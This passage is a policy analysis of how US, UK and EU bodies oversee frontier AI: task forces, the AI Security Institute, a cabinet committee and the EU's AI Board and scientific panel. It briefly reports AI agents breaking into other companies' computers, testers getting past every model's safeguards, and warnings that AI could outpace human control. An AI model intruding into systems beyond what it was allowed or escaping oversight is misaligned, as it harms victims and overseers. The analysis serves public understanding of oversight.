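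The spokesperson described this legal protection as applying to infrastructure operators, who are usually the victims of an attack. Developers may need it more, because a company whose model has broken into someone else's computers faces a much greater risk of prosecution or a lawsuit than the victim does. The task force is asking developers for early warnings while it sets up a committee for the Justice Department and the FTC, so a cautious company lawyer would want to know whether that committee will receive the warnings.

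Such a link is reasonable because an enforcer that never hears of serious failures cannot punish negligence. The government could reconcile the two aims by promising lighter treatment to companies that report promptly, as the EU does in aviation. The task force may be working on this, but by early December no such promise had appeared in accounts of its meetings.

### The Justice Department's own task force

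The Justice Department set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October, two days before the White House group adopted its charter, and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the Attorney General or his designees co-chair the task force, and he has designated the Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General. Other members come from parts of the department including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Division.

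Much of the task force's work is coordination within the department. Dozens of US Attorneys' Offices bring federal cases around the country, and two of them could start investigating the same AI company without knowing about each other's work. The task force is supposed to prevent this, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful uses of AI. It also absorbs the work of an earlier AI task force, which the department announced in January 2026. It is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

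To do this, the task force needs to know about cases early. The memorandum says prosecutors and other officials should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or finalise a settlement. This is weaker than a standing duty because it applies "from time to time" and at the task force's request. The National Law Review finds no separate approval requirement in the text, but expects notification to slow some investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

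This information exchange is fairly well designed. The memorandum specifies who sends a notice, who receives it and when it is due, which is more than outsiders know about Michael's protocols. It leaves open what happens after the notice is received. The White House task force includes people who negotiate with AI companies and report to the president, so details of an open investigation passed through this point of contact could influence those negotiations, or the negotiations could influence the investigation.

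The planned guidance, which will cover how prosecutors evaluate a company's compliance measures, could matter as much to developers as the notices. The Justice Department would provide part of the protection that developers lack if prosecutors gave credit for prompt reporting. If the guidance doesn't address reporting, lawyers will probably advise their clients to disclose as little as possible.

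### Consultation and seats

In his post, Trump promised to engage with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The White House's account of the October meeting also mentions civil liberties advocates. These groups are to be consulted, but none has a reported seat on the task force.

A member normally sees the papers, hears what other agencies know and can propose agenda items. A group that officials only consult answers their questions and may never learn how they used the answers. While Michael's staff were still designing the new reporting system, for example, a civil liberties organisation with a seat could ask whether the system would give intelligence agencies access to users' conversations.

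The charter reportedly lists two participants from outside the current government, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The Hindustan Times identifies them by their former offices, not as representatives of civil society, and does not say whether they have a vote. Ferguson can speak for consumers through the FTC, though regulators and consumer groups do not always agree on what is in consumers' interests.

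AI companies don't have a seat either, but they deal regularly with the task force through the Accord. The December meeting gave them a chance to negotiate dates with the officials responsible. No similar meeting with consumer or civil liberties groups seems to have followed the October promise, though the White House might not announce one. If this continues, the February report will draw on much closer contact with the companies than with the people their products affect.

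### The dispute over authority

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment as a sign that AI was getting attention at the highest level. But he told MeriTalk that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have", including whether it would cover safety standards or reviews of advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public-relations exercise.

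All three critics have proposals of their own. Warner introduced a bill in July for testing models before release and for voluntary incident reports. Trahan co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Gottheimer announced a bill on AI agents in September. They therefore have a reason to criticize the White House's alternative. Still, no one had fully answered Warner's question two months later. According to press accounts, the body can ask, coordinate and recommend. The accounts mention no legal power to demand a document from a developer or to stop a release.

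Trahan's objection is about how long the task force will last. Congress did not create it, so this president or the next could dissolve it without congressional approval. A developer deciding how much to invest in a reporting system would have to guess whether anyone will receive its reports in 2029. The known mandate also centres on a report due in February, and the administration has not made clear what the task force will do afterwards. The US financial-stability council, by contrast, is established by law and continues to meet when administrations change.

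The administration's first argument is for speed. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that the president prioritizes outpacing China and preserving AI's economic gains over public concerns about the technology. On this view, new rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on.

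A second, better argument from speed is that the companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing the Accord, while Congress has yet to pass a federal AI law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who worked with Trahan on AI legislation, calling the congressional route "a frustratingly slow process." He and Trahan had split their draft into eleven bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, a problem of shared responsibility much like the one the agencies have.

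Trump also argues that the country has the laws it needs. He said in September that the government would be "looking for BAD" and could do so with the existing criminal and civil justice system. That system works well enough against a fraudster who uses AI to steal money, but less well when an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone at the company meaning it to, because serious crimes usually require intent. Criminal cases also tend to come after the damage, when it is too late to change a model's release.

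Clayton expects rules for AI to grow out of dialogue and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, deal with risk. That comparison supports his critics at least as much, since banks are open with the Federal Reserve partly because it can inspect their books and restrict their business. The task force would lack those powers unless it borrowed some from another agency. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that a company that spends more time on safety risks falling behind rivals that don't, so a voluntary promise becomes harder to keep as competition increases.

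### A regulator in the Commerce Department

In July, Bloomberg reported that administration officials were considering a more permanent body, a new watchdog for frontier models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by industry and polices stockbrokers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as an independent regulator that would take input from industry. The Accord and the task force came two months later and included no such body.

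Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues find that all three have the same basic structure. The regulator would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government would gain the power to block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
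| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

SAFE AI is a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, which is earlier than TRAINS or the June order on early access can guarantee. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This would address the gap in Trump's argument from existing law, because a victim would not have to show that anyone at the company meant to cause harm.

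Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's requirement for approval would mostly formalise what the administration already does, even though it sounds like the sharpest break with current policy. They may be thinking of the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. By contrast, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a move towards self-policing and away from the government scrutiny of the June order. Each description fits part of the record, because the written policy has become lighter but officials can still step in when a particular model worries them. Under a licensing law, developers would at least know the conditions in advance.

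FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the proposals, but its first version, from July, is the most detailed about how information would be shared. It would install an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could penalise the company if it did not comply.

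The July text also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It created a public register of frontier developers and required GAO to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audit. The Accord has no equivalent check on auditors' independence. Trahan has since reworked the bill without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, summarise a Politico account that the new version expands the incident reports and adds audits of AI systems that help to build new ones.

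A legal deadline would be more effective than the task force's warnings at getting reports submitted, but the regulator would still rely on the cyber agency and the intelligence services to interpret them. A body like the Super Intelligence Force would remain useful for this, though it could then work with reports required by law.

A safety regulator would also fit awkwardly within Commerce, because the department promotes American trade and decides which chips companies may sell abroad. In November, lawmakers criticised its handling of suspected chip smuggling by a large Nvidia customer, though the department said it had followed proper procedure. A regulator there would need some protection from the department's other aims, although the smuggling case doesn't show that Commerce would regulate AI models leniently.

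CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing a Politico report, describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Under the draft, Commerce could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend a model, a restriction in which Anthropic has an obvious interest after the June restriction. The judge would give developers a neutral hearing, but this would take time, and the threshold would exclude many serious failures. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft reasonable but weaker than FRONTIER.

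None of this will replace the task force soon. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for rules on frontier models. But their 56 Senate seats are fewer than the 60 votes most bills need there, and well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto by Trump. He will receive the task force's report in February, about a month after the new Congress meets.

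## The United Kingdom: a testing institute, a Prime Minister's taskforce and a cabinet committee

Britain has moved its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, into the Prime Minister's office. In November 2026, AISI's directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister about risks they thought were growing. CAISI, its American counterpart, has had no such direct access to the president. But neither AISI nor the newer bodies around it can make a developer hand over a model.

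The government has built this arrangement in stages since 2023. When it announced the two newest bodies, it named the people in charge but no other members.

| Body | Who leads it | Named members | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor | An advisory board of researchers and security officials | Research the risks of the most capable models |
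| AI Safety Institute (November 2023), now the AI Security Institute | Directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (in 2026) | Not a committee; it has its own research staff | Study what advanced AI can do, and develop and test ways to reduce the risks |
| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce (July 2026) | Lord Vallance as chair, with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan | No list in the announcement | Direct the government's AI strategy and spread AI through public services |
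| AI Cabinet Committee (November 2026) | Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister | No list in the announcement | Pursue the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely" |

### From a temporary taskforce to a testing institute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. That year his government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million.

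The taskforce was a team of researchers, so other parts of government took part through its advisory board. Three of the members the government named in September 2023 held security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano also joined, as did Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice chair was Matt Clifford, who was preparing the government's AI summit.

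In the water-plant case, Keast-Butler could have asked her own staff whether a foreign group wanted the attack code. TRAINS gets its security knowledge from the specialists who run its tests, while the British board drew on senior people who could arrange access within their agencies. But the board only gave advice, and its membership list doesn't show how often the security officials shared what they knew.

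Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It took over the taskforce's work and its advisory board. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle, then the science secretary, nevertheless told Parliament that ministers had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

The AI Security Institute calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security, and Transformer's comparison of its staff and budget with CAISI's is consistent with that claim. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public account of its results, covers two years of testing. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) put the number of models tested at more than thirty. By then, the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects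 of chemistry and biology, and testers could still get past every model's safeguards.

AISI's findings can also reach companies quickly. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos and found it unusually capable at cyber offence. Ministers passed this finding to companies in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), about a week after Anthropic announced the model. That was faster than the FBI briefing that arrived five months late, but a letter to every business leader is too general for a water company to learn from it which controllers to replace.

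### The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for a loss of control over AI. Narayan (2026) replied in March, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that many experts took the possibility seriously, and pointed to AISI's research. That research can show how control might fail, but AISI cannot order a hospital trust or a power company to prepare for it.

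Burnham became Prime Minister in July and created a central body for AI, the AI Taskforce, the same month. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes its leadership and reporting lines. Lord Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. The taskforce itself reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service. Narayan also "leads" the taskforce and attends Cabinet.

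The two reporting lines could cause trouble. If Vallance and Narayan disagreed about a warning from AISI, each could take his view to the Prime Minister, and the announcement does not specify whose would prevail. This may matter little while they get on, but their successors may not, which is why GAO asks agencies, in its checklist, to clarify roles in writing.

Oversight of developers is a small part of the taskforce's work. The taskforce's remit is to transform public services and promote growth. It is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce, which bought and delivered vaccines during the pandemic and had a clear measure of success. Vallance also chairs a project to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge, so he has a second reason to want AI companies to invest in Britain.

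The announcement's most important change for oversight is that responsibility for AISI moves from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which brings together Downing Street, core functions of the Cabinet Office and the taskforce. The announcement contains no rule on which AISI findings go to the taskforce, how soon, or what the taskforce must do with them. It also does not mention AISI's advisory board.

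AISI already had a personal link to Downing Street before the move. The Star reported that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an adviser to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. Such a link works well while the Prime Minister listens to the adviser, but the next Prime Minister may choose someone else. Moving the whole institute makes the link less dependent on one person.

Burnham told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister a place in Cabinet but was now extremely relieved he had done so, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He credited Narayan with raising his colleagues' understanding of AI. Burnham was praising his own appointment, but this is a rare account of a Cabinet seat changing what other ministers know.

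### A model the testers did not get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026, but not to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

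Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, presented this as the company's choice. Politico gave another explanation later in September. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays Politico's report, the US National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

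That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conduct, because at about the same time AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps the Americans had finished with Astra by then, or the policy was newer than the official implied. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month, while Mint's account identifies only Mythos 5.1.

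De Zoete, AISI's director, defended the institute in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that AISI's relationships let it test models that mark jumps in capability across the industry. His defence has some merit, because a tester that sees the strongest models from several companies can follow the general trend even if it misses one, but it cannot warn anybody about a dangerous ability that only the missed model has.

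British ministers and officials spent the next weeks negotiating. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan on talks with the US government and the developers, including at a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that the announcement did not specify all the others. It was therefore unclear whether AISI had obtained Mythos 5.1.

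Narayan himself was careful about how long the access would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has no other developer of comparable size. AISI therefore needs each developer's consent and, at least sometimes, the White House's.

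### The October measures

Narayan made his announcement in a speech accompanying a package of new measures, which the Cabinet Office describes in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In the most concrete part, the government will extend two pilots that used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its own computers. Narayan added that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The White House has not published this sort of figure for Gold Eagle. However, the British figure covers only government systems and comes from the government itself.

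Other measures deal with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their networks, are working out how the government should respond if agents cause a serious incident. AISI's researchers know how agents behave in tests, and NCSC staff know what an attack looks like to its target.

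In October, ministers also promised to examine how developers or operators might report serious incidents and near misses, possibly under rules linked to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Such reporting would fill a clear gap, because no British rule specific to frontier models would require the developer in the water-plant case to tell anyone in government about its test. But the government committed only to studying the question with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to comply.

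Near misses are harder to cover than incidents, because an incident usually leaves a victim who may complain, while often only the developer knows about a near miss. A duty to report near misses would depend on the developer's staff recognising them and feeling free to report them. Narayan urged companies to listen when their scientists warn of serious dangers, and not to release a system whose risks they cannot control. He could only urge them, because legislation was still a promise. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes his pledge to "legislate wherever necessary".

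### The letter of 29 November

The clearest example of information moving through the British arrangement took three days. On Saturday 28 November Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. AISI's letter to him is dated the next day. On Monday he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' specialist committees, and published the whole letter that afternoon.

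ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes AISI's tests of how long a cyber task AI can complete by itself. AISI had found that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months. The strongest models since then have improved even faster.

de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, went beyond cyber security. They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would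 be adequate for much more capable systems. They also cautioned that signs of such a process might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

Their central conclusion was that AI's capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they were highly uncertain about this, and the cyber results don't remove that uncertainty. Models are quickly becoming able to complete longer hacking tasks, which matters, but they may still need people to choose research questions and judge results. The companies hold most of the evidence on this, which is presumably why Burnham telephoned them.

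*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what the Prime Minister decided or announced that Monday, but only some of it plausibly follows from the letter.

| Announcement on 30 November | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| A new AI Cabinet Committee with Burnham as chair | AISI's warnings and his talks with developers, though officials may have planned it earlier |
| AI safety as a priority for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | The same |
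| An investigation, an expert-led review and a check of every department's cyber defences | An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before |
| A review of whether the cyber bill should cover government services | Probably the same attack |
| £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence | The Budget, which came before the statement |

The statement does not attribute each decision to a cause, so the right-hand column is an inference. The letter's effect is especially hard to isolate because of the attack on the pensions ministry. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, and that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack and these reports might have led the Prime Minister to set up a committee even without the letter.

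Even so, the episode compares well with what is known of the US system. A technical body gave the Prime Minister an alarming but heavily qualified judgement, and he repeated the qualifications in public and released the text within a day. In the US, CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on the Anthropic restriction, and CAISI no longer publishes them.

Another explanation for the speed of publication is that Burnham was about to give evidence to a committee and wanted support for his G20 plan. The letter helped with both, so he asked AISI to publish it. Nobody outside government can tell whether AISI has sent Downing Street other, less convenient warnings, or whether an institute inside the Prime Minister's office could publish one against his wishes. An institute that close to the Prime Minister gets its warnings read, but he also has some control over who else sees them.

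The episode also does not show that developers reliably share information. Amodei and Hassabis answered Burnham's questions voluntarily, and he had yet to reach Sam Altman of OpenAI when his office issued its statement. The letter concerned a general trend and led to no known change in the release of any model. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models.

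AISI influences particular models by working directly with their developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's release documents show that its results reach the engineers who can fix a weakness. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report of the hearing, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told MPs that the company could halt a model's training or deployment if AISI or the security services raised an alarm. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic promised to withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing.

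Both men added that they cannot always switch off a model that another company hosts. Under its promise, Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is convincing. It would find this hardest to do impartially when a model is about to earn a lot of money.

### What the cabinet committee could add

Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who decide on behalf of the whole Cabinet, and their decisions bind every department. Burnham's committee therefore has a power that the July taskforce lacks. Suppose AISI reported that a new model could attack the controllers in water plants. The environment department is responsible for water, the NCSC would know how to advise the operators, and the Treasury might have to pay for new equipment. If these bodies disagreed, the taskforce could try to persuade them, but a committee under the Prime Minister could settle the matter in one meeting.

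With Burnham as chair, other ministers have a reason to attend in person. The drawback is that a Prime Minister has little time for a technical subject in a week without a crisis. Much will depend on the officials who prepare the papers, and the announcement doesn't identify them.

The announcement also leaves out the other members, the terms of reference, how often the committee will meet and how it relates to the taskforce. British governments usually publish lists of cabinet committees with their members and remits, so some of these details may be published later. The papers and discussions normally stay secret, so outsiders may learn who sits on the committee but not whether AISI's directors attend or whether ministers read the institute's findings before deciding. Burnham has invited other parties into the discussion of AI, but a cabinet committee is for members of the government, so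 it will have no civil-society members.

### Regulators that coordinate without a statute

The government told the House of Lords that existing regulators oversee the use of AI and that AISI's findings will inform them, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Ministers do not expect AISI itself to regulate anyone. The existing regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the competition, data protection and communications regulators founded in 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, became a full member in 2021.

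The forum works very differently from the bodies around the Prime Minister. It has no statutory basis, and no minister chairs it. The four regulators contribute their time, publish a joint work plan and share a small staff under a chief executive. In 2024 they opened a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, for companies whose products fell under more than one regulator. For example, a firm developing a chatbot for financial advice could ask the hub one question and get a joint answer about financial rules and personal data.

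Each member of the forum has legal powers that AISI lacks. The data protection regulator can require a company to hand over information, and the communications regulator can fine online platforms. But the forum cannot use these powers itself or order a member to use them. It also cannot give members legal permission to share information, so the competition regulator may share a company's confidential data with the others only where its own legislation allows.

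The forum's membership limits what it can do about frontier models. None of its four members regulates water or tests models for dangerous capabilities, and none is an intelligence or cyber-security agency. No member would be the obvious one to receive a warning about code for attacking water plants. The forum is better suited to everyday uses of AI that fall between two sets of rules, and a small shared staff may well be enough for that.

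The House of Lords' Communications and Digital Committee thought in 2021 that voluntary cooperation would not be enough for digital regulation in general. It wanted Parliament to put the forum on a statutory footing with an independent chair, and to give regulators duties to consult one another and powers to share information. The government supported the forum's work but did not adopt the proposal for a statute. The voluntary design let the regulators start quickly and add a member within a year, but no law requires a regulator that loses interest to keep taking part.

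### Criticism in Parliament

AISI's predecessor appeared promptly before Parliament. Hogarth gave public evidence on 12 September 2023, a few months after his appointment (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023). AISI was slower three years later. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that his Commons committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. Byrne called this no way for a public institution to work with Parliament.

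An institute with a direct line to the Prime Minister may feel less need to answer anyone else. AISI may also have been busy, because it was changing departments and testing GPT-6 Astra that summer.

In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, and what rules required developers to report such incidents. She also objected that Clifford, the former vice chair of the 2023 advisory board, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Few people in Britain understand frontier AI, and developers and government both want to hire them.

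The Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Burnham about the withheld model at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association report. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, but said it could also help keep people safer and pointed to Narayan's place in Cabinet. His answer did not address how AISI would get the model. The Cabinet Office replied separately that the institute was the best funded in the world, still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested Astra.

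On 18 November, Byrne's committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, set out the full case for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. Several concern the flow of information: no legal power to obtain models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, and too little protection for whistleblowers. Former employees of AI companies had told the committee that contracts and financial pressure discourage staff from raising concerns.

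According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules. The regulator, rather than AISI, could pause dangerous training, delay a release or suspend a service.

Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would avoid the problem with candour that CAISI has because it shares a department with the export-control office. But the regulator would need AISI's findings to do its job, and developers would soon realise that anything they showed AISI could reach the regulator. Separation would protect candour only if the law specified what AISI must pass on and what it may withhold.

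Others doubt that Britain should wait for developers to volunteer. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would give Britain some leverage, but a developer could respond by releasing its best models elsewhere first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 for other reasons. British companies and public services would then go without them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow, and the risk of losing access to models is a large part of the reason.

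The government has partly answered these critics. Its October measures covered near misses and incident reports, which Onwurah and later Byrne's committee had raised. On 30 November, Burnham included independent checks on developers among the principles he wants other countries to accept, but his statement that day contained no plan for a British AI regulator or for a legal right to test models. Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so the formal response to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in mid-January 2027.

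## The European Union: a board, a scientific panel and an advisory forum set up by law

Parliamentary critics in Britain want compulsory incident reports and a legal power to obtain models. The European Union already has versions of both. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the powers to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026.

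The Act also sets up three advisory bodies alongside the AI Office. The AI Board represents the member states, the scientific panel consists of independent experts, and the advisory forum includes companies, civil society and academics. None of them can give the office orders. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text shows no change to the article on the Board.

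| Body | Members | Leadership | When it can give advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | One representative per member state | A chair from among the representatives | On request or on its own initiative |
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | A chair and a vice-chair, whom the members nominate | On request, but it can send an alert on its own initiative |
| Advisory forum | 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, plus permanent seats for EU agencies and standards bodies | Two elected co-chairs | At the request of the Board or the Commission |

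### The AI Board

Representatives serve for three years, and their governments can renew the term once. According to the European Commission's *Article 65*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how EU institutions handle personal data, takes part as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote. The Board can invite other authorities and experts when a topic concerns them.

Each country has one seat on the Board and is left to coordinate its own ministries. Article 65 therefore requires governments to send someone with the authority to coordinate the national bodies that apply the Act and to collect information from them. In the water-plant case, the AI Office would send a warning to 27 representatives, each of whom would have to find the right cyber agency and water regulator at home. How well this works may depend on whether the representative already knows those agencies.

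The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, and those rules set out how it votes on all other matters. The AI Office provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. This helps information reach the Board, because the staff who write the agenda are colleagues of those who receive developers' reports. But the Board also depends on the office it advises to identify what needs discussing.

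The Board met officially for the first time on 10 September 2024, according to MLex's *EU's AI Board meeting sheds light on scientific panel*, and held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026. Meeting roughly every three months suits policy questions better than emergencies. At the tenth meeting, members discussed AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. They also heard about industrial strategy, small businesses, tests of autonomous vehicles and AI literacy. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports no opinion or recommendation about any particular model.

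Ireland chaired that meeting because it held the presidency of the EU Council, which rotates every six months. Under new rules that the Board endorsed the same day, members will elect a chair for two years, starting with the meeting in early March. A two-year term gives the chair time to follow a request to a developer through to its outcome.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The panel's 60 experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute on artificialintelligenceact.eu, each EU country gets one to three experts, and at least 80% of the panel must come from the EU or the European countries associated with its market. The European Commission lists ten members from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio, who also sat on the British taskforce's advisory board.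 The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

Experts on the panel cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, and they also sign declarations of confidentiality.

These rules cover obvious conflicts of interest but probably not subtler ones. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so the people who know such models best may work for organisations that depend on developers' goodwill, even if no money changes hands. Excluding all of these people would make the panel more independent but leave it with much less expertise on frontier models.

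The panel's main formal power is the qualified alert, a warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Article 90 of the Act lets the panel issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the "systemic risk" category, which carries the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An alert must identify a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

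After an alert from the scientific panel, the AI Office informs the Board and may use its powers to investigate. Unlike the EPA, it need not publish a response to its advisers. The panel cannot demand documents from a company, but it can ask the Commission to do so if it shows why it needs the information.

The Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings up to late November 2026 mention no qualified alert. The panel may not have wanted to issue one, because it had found that it could influence the AI Office less formally by suggesting questions for the office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The drawback is that these suggestions reach only the office, whereas the office must tell the Board about an alert before it acts.

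### The advisory forum

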